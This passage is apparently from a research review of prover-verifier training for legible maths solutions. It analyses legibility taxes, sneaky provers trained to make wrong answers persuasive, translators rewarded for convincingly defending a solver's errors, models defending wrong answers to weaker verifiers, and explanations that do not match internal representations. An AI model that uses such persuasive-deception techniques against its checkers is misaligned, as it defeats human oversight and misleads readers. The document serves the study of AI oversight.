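In each round, the model's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect for about a third of the problems. The researchers excluded these so that each remaining problem could supply both correct and incorrect solutions. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the problems the model always got wrong, where a reader would most need a warning.

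### The size of the tax

Kirchner and colleagues show the models' accuracies only in graphs. Kim and Lee read these as about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the correctness-only model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which makes the legibility tax about 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. These figures are consistent if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

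Whether easier checking is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often readers make mistakes. The table gives a rough illustration with invented error rates. It assumes that each model attempts 100 problems, that readers err twice as often on the correctness-only model's solutions, in line with OpenAI's "nearly twice", and that they are as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one.

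| Readers' error rate (checkable, correctness-only) | Right and wrong answers accepted, checkable model | Right and wrong answers accepted, correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 54 right, 4 wrong | 64 right, 4 wrong |
| 20%, 40% | 48 right, 8 wrong | 48 right, 8 wrong |
| 25%, 50% | 45 right, 10 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong |

The checkable model gives twice as many wrong answers, but readers miss half as large a share of them, so they accept the same number of wrong answers from both models. The checkable model is better only if readers misjudge more than 20% of its solutions. On problems this easy, a 20-point drop in accuracy could therefore cancel most of the benefit for someone who only wants right answers. Checkability would compare better if the drop were smaller, or if the correctness-only model's wrong answers were much harder to detect than its right answers were to recognize.

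The idea of such a tax comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) by Jan Leike, a coauthor of the OpenAI study. Leike defined a performance tax as the performance an aligned model loses compared with an unaligned version, though he did not use the phrase "legibility tax". He preferred to measure this by the extra computation needed to make up the loss. If a model has to produce two solutions and choose the better one to regain its old performance, the tax is 100%.

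Kirchner and colleagues did not measure the loss in accuracy in this way, although their method supplies a verifier that could choose between attempts. If a model with 60% accuracy made two independent attempts and the verifier always picked a correct one when there was one, accuracy would be 1 − 0.4², or 84%. That would more than recover the loss, but the estimate is too optimistic because the verifier makes mistakes and the attempts are not independent, since the model got some problems right or wrong every time.

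Leike also argued that how much a tax matters depends on what the model is used for. In a competitive market, even a 10% tax might drive customers to a less aligned product. Research on aligning AI systems doesn't have to compete for customers, so he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable there in some circumstances.

### Possible causes of the tax

The reward for convincing solutions is only one possible cause of the helpful prover's drop in accuracy. The drop usually came toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it happened because the helpful and sneaky roles shared parameters. Learning to write wrong answers may have damaged the model's ability to write correct ones.

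The amounts of training also differed. The correctness-only model was trained on one objective for up to 8,000 steps. The prover in the main experiment started over each round, spent about half of its attempts in the sneaky role, and stopped training as soon as that role succeeded. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from the prover having had less practice at solving problems.

A fairer comparison might also stop the correctness-only training early. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. If some early version had matched the checkable model on both accuracy and legibility, stopping training at that point would have achieved the same result as the game.

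Kim and Lee suggest that another cause was the prover having no chance to reason before writing its explanation. Later attempts address this by separating solving from proving.

For comparison, Kim and Lee repeated the original game with small open models, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the prover and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier. The prover solved 9.6% of grade-school problems before training, 57.0% after training for correctness alone and 22.3% after the game. It kept only about 27% of the improvement from training for correctness alone, compared with half at OpenAI.

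This is evidence that a tax exists, but not of how large it is. Kim and Lee used a different reinforcement learning method, prompts and verifier loss. They also rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. They did not test the solutions on people.

### Harder problems

The 45-second limit was meant to make the contractors less capable than the model. With enough time, most of them could probably have solved the problems. Someone reading a research proof may have plenty of time but lack the knowledge to see why a step is wrong, and a time limit does not reproduce that difficulty. Clear layout helps a hurried reader find the relevant calculation, but it may do little to help a reader who cannot tell whether that calculation is the right one.

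The training also needs the correct answer to every problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers might keep doing so when the answers are unknown. They trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human test of prover-verifier training with harder problems. In the closest study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems at about the level of the American Mathematics Competitions for high-school students. Each student judged eight answers without the model's explanation and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

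That difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance. Still, the result is no evidence that ordinary explanations helped these students, who may have been able to check the answers by solving the problems themselves. The solutions did not come from a model trained with a prover-verifier game, so we cannot tell from this study whether such training would have helped.

Zhu and colleagues also used language models as judges to compare seven solvers. They measured how often the judges, given a solver's explanation, correctly decided whether its answer was right. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy or hard to judge without the explanation. The most accurate solvers tended to score among the lowest, mainly because the judges missed more of their wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong solver makes mistakes only on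 difficult questions, and the adjustment for difficulty is rough.

Their comparison within a single model is more informative about training. It used wrong answers to grade-school problems that judges had accepted when they saw no explanation. For the open model Tulu 3.1, judges who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of these after the model had learned from worked examples, but only 60.2% after further training on preferred responses. This matches the concern behind the prover-verifier game, since a verifier that sees only fluent text has to learn to detect errors from something other than fluency.

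Other researchers have tested weaker verifiers on harder questions without involving people. Hammond and Adam-Day (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2024) extended Anil's game to new forms of exchange between provers and verifiers, and tested it on code checking with language models. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions when challenged by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet knew it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defense.

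Those rates are low for a verifier with no special training, but Sonnet had not been specially trained to deceive, whereas Kirchner's sneaky provers were trained until they found something that worked. The acceptance rate for correct answers also matters, because a verifier that rejects everything would accept no wrong answers either.

How well a verifier performs depends on more than its size. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was much smaller than the prover it questioned, yet every answer it passed with high confidence on graduate-level chemistry was correct. Gemini Flash-Lite also raised challenges but then accepted any reply that sounded confident. A prover trained against a verifier like that would learn to sound confident whether or not its mathematics was correct.

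## Later attempts to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax would be smaller if one model solved the problem and a second turned its reasoning into a proof. They also favored the split for safety, because training pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions there, and using a separate translator would avoid that pressure.

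### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They trained a Llama 2 solver to answer grade-school problems correctly, then froze it. A second copy of Llama 2, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution. In its faithful role, the translator has to end with the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it is given the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier, a smaller Qwen2 model, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones among those the translator writes in both roles. Kim and Lee alternated between training the translator and the verifier for eight rounds.

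"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the answer, so it could replace the solver's argument with a different one and still count as fully faithful. The translator's text is therefore no evidence of how the solver found the answer, and anyone who wants to know that still has to read the solver's own working.

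### A definition that allows wrong answers

Kirchner's completeness condition required the helpful prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee consider this unnatural because a realistic model gets some problems wrong but may still prove the others well. Their definition of completeness requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution from the prover. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, and a prover is checkable if some verifier meets both conditions.

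Suppose a prover solves 57 of 100 problems, and the verifier accepts those 57 solutions and would reject any incorrect one. The prover fails the old definition because of the other 43 problems, but it meets the new one. However, the new definition doesn't require the prover to be accurate. A prover that gets every problem wrong also meets it, since it has no correct solutions for the verifier to accept. A claim of checkability in this sense therefore means little unless the prover's accuracy is reported too.

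Kim and Lee prove a theorem similar to the original. At a verifier-leading equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier and translator together satisfy both conditions. In that ideal case, a reader would get the solver's full accuracy and a reliable warning about every wrong answer. As before, the proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists.

### What the translator learns when the solver is wrong

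In the theoretical game, a translator in the faithful role gets a higher reward the more it convinces the verifier, whether or not the solver was right. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both roles are trying to get a wrong answer accepted. A perfect verifier would reject both attempts, but a fallible reader would face the most persuasive case the translator could make for a mistake.

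In practice, they used a different reward. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and they rescale the verifier's scores within each group to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version gets a reward of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its score is average or lower. Otherwise, it gets its rescaled score v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if the solver was wrong. The table shows the rewards for four invented versions that all keep the solver's answer.

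| Rescaled verifier score (v′) | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign seems intended to stop the translator from making wrong answers persuasive, but it only partly does so. When the solver is wrong, the least convincing version would serve a reader best, but it gets the largest penalty, and the version just above average does best. In any group of four, not just this example, no score can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so even the most convincing version loses less than the 2 points that a below-average version loses.

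The training method compares each reward with the average of the other three in its group. In the last column, the differences are 0, +1.6, −0.8 and −0.8. Training would leave the most convincing version about as likely as before, make the second more likely and make the two least convincing ones less likely. The translator therefore still learns to defend wrong answers convincingly, though training pushes it less strongly to do so than when the solver is right. A reward of −v′ for every score would have favored the least convincing version. Even then, the translator could treat wrong solutions differently only if it could recognize them.

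If the translator notices the solver's mistake and corrects it, its answer no longer matches the solver's and it receives a reward of −2. It could keep the wrong answer and mention a doubt, but a well-trained verifier would presumably lower the score. DeepSeekMath-V2's prover, by contrast, earned some credit for admitting a flaw. The solver had also trained on the problems used to train the translator, so it was probably right more often on those than on new problems, and the translator may have trained on relatively few wrong solutions.

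### What the accuracy figures show

On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were almost exactly as accurate as the solver's.

| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee conclude that their method avoids the legibility tax. The accuracy gap of 0.1 percentage points is a difference of one problem. But their prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and instructed it to end with that number. To keep the accuracy, the translator mostly had to copy the answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. A program that appended the solver's answer to a random paragraph would have been 57.0% accurate.

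There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the new text is easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, and they give no test figures for the verifier's accuracy. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier became harder to fool. The faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. In a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third of the size, they saw only limited improvement in legibility.

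The paper's own sample gives reason to doubt that shorter solutions were better. The problem is to find the total number of books borrowed over two days, given that a librarian recorded 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before checkability training, the translator's solution was wordy but included the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it listed yesterday's 42 books, calculated today's 126, and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round showed the same two steps but answered 126, so a reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the missing addition.

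One sample cannot show how common such gaps are, but the game does not prevent them. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 can check the solution without the sum written out, so its scores may not reward the translator for including it.

The comparison with the original game is also uncertain, because only the new system could reason before writing the text that the verifier judged. A fairer test would let a single prover reason privately and train it to make only its final proof checkable. If that prover matched the solver's accuracy, a separate translator would be unnecessary.

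Separation also requires the system to write two texts for every problem, a drawback that accuracy does not measure. If the translation is as long as the solution, the system writes roughly twice as much, which is close to a 100% tax by Leike's measure of extra computation. Shorter translations would add less computation, and for many uses the increase would be acceptable.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

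A different approach keeps a single text and rewards it for being useful to another model. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned something close to transfer utility into a training reward. (This is Hyunseok Lee, not Kim's coauthor Juho Lee.) Their main model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes a solution to a competition problem. The training program cuts the solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a frozen 3-billion-parameter model, the receiver, continues from there. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the total is

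R = 0.1 × (own answer correct) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer correct)

A solution therefore earns 0.1 if only the larger model can finish it correctly and 1.0 if only the receiver can. Despite this weighting, the larger model's accuracy did not fall.

| Model and test | Before training | Correctness only | With the transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5, grade-school problems | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
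| Qwen2.5, AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5, AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The transfer reward did not lower Qwen's accuracy, and Lee and colleagues report that it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 2.5 times fewer training steps. Llama's accuracy on a single attempt was five points lower than with correctness-only training. Llama did better with the transfer reward only when the answer was chosen by a vote across many attempts, scoring 63.4% against 59.8% with 64 attempts. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 also dropped to 74.0%, below the correctness-only result, when a Llama model served as the receiver. Whether the transfer reward lowers accuracy may therefore depend on which models are paired.

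Late in correctness-only training, the receiver succeeded less often at finishing Qwen's partial solutions, although Qwen's own accuracy held steady. With the transfer reward, the receiver's success rate kept rising. The receiver was the same model that had supplied the reward, so the result does not show that other readers would benefit equally.

Lee and colleagues present one pair of solutions to the same problem about infinite sums, both with the right answer. They point to an inconsistency in the correctness-only model's intermediate steps and describe the other model's argument as coherent. The example is encouraging, but one pair cannot establish a general improvement, and they did not measure how legible the solutions were to people.

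Finishing a solution is also a different skill from checking one. The receiver never has to reject a wrong argument, and no sneaky model tries to mislead it, so the training does not address soundness. A model could earn the transfer reward by stating its answer before the cut. The transfer-trained model's advantage was larger when the receiver saw only the opening of a solution. This could be because its early steps were more informative, as Lee and colleagues believe, but stating the answer early would produce the same pattern.

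Training a model to write less can also affect its chain of thought. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods of rewarding shorter reasoning. Faithfulness fell in most cases, mainly because the models' final outputs became less consistent, not because information disappeared from the reasoning. However, some methods cut the length by 40–65% with no loss of faithfulness. A monitor could usually still detect when something added to the prompt had changed the answer, though very heavy compression sometimes made this harder. These tests measure whether the reasoning shows what influenced an answer, not whether a reader could find a mistake in the shorter text.

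### Why information inside the model did not reach the explanation

Instead of rewarding the text, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained the model's internal activity to carry a verifier's verdict. Their models write an explanation followed by a short formal claim, such as whether a proof is valid or how fast a program runs. A program supplies the correct verdict. During training, a simple classifier reads the model's average internal activity over the explanation and tries to predict that verdict. The total loss is

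L = L(text) + λ₁ × L(claim) + λ₂ × L(classifier)

The first term trains the model to predict the next word of example texts, the second to make the right claim, and the third to make the verdict readable from the model's internal activity.

In a test with simple Lean theorems, the third term raised the classifier's accuracy from about chance to 100%, as intended. But the classifier was relying on what the explanations said about the proofs instead of checking the proofs themselves. When Ananthula and Kumarappan paired valid proofs with explanations of why they fail, and invalid proofs with explanations of why they work, a classifier trained on the explanations followed the explanation every time.

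The clearest failure came when the models explained computer programs. Across 12 kinds of claim, the classifier identified the right value from the internal activity 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the third term, but the explanations described the wrong programs. For example, the model correctly labeled a sorting program's running time as proportional to n², then wrote that the program adds up a list in a single pass, in time proportional to n. In the examples reviewed, the explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

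Both could happen at once because of how the loss is built. Only the first term trains the model's choice of words, and it rewards imitating the example explanations. Any internal pattern that the classifier can read can satisfy the third term, whatever words accompany it. Raising the third term's weight, λ₂, from 1 to 10,000 made no difference to the text because the classifier was already nearly perfect after one pass through the data. Its loss was so close to zero that even multiplying it by a large number left the model almost nothing to learn from.

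Ananthula and Kumarappan call the gap structural, but their training data made it much more likely. They deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so a model that imitated its examples well would describe the wrong program. The experiment shows that the extra term could not overcome the effect of this mismatched data, but not that a model trained on accurate explanations would also fail to put into words what it represents internally. The models were also tiny by current standards, at 124 million parameters in the main comparison. Models pretrained on ordinary text did no better than models trained from scratch, but both were the same size.

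Their proposed remedy is reinforcement learning that rewards what the model writes. The study of table questions supports this, because citations supported the written steps far more often when the reward included that support. The choice of what to reward would still matter. In the programming experiment, the short formal claims were already about 98% present in the output while the prose was wrong, so rewarding only those claims could leave the explanation as misleading as before.
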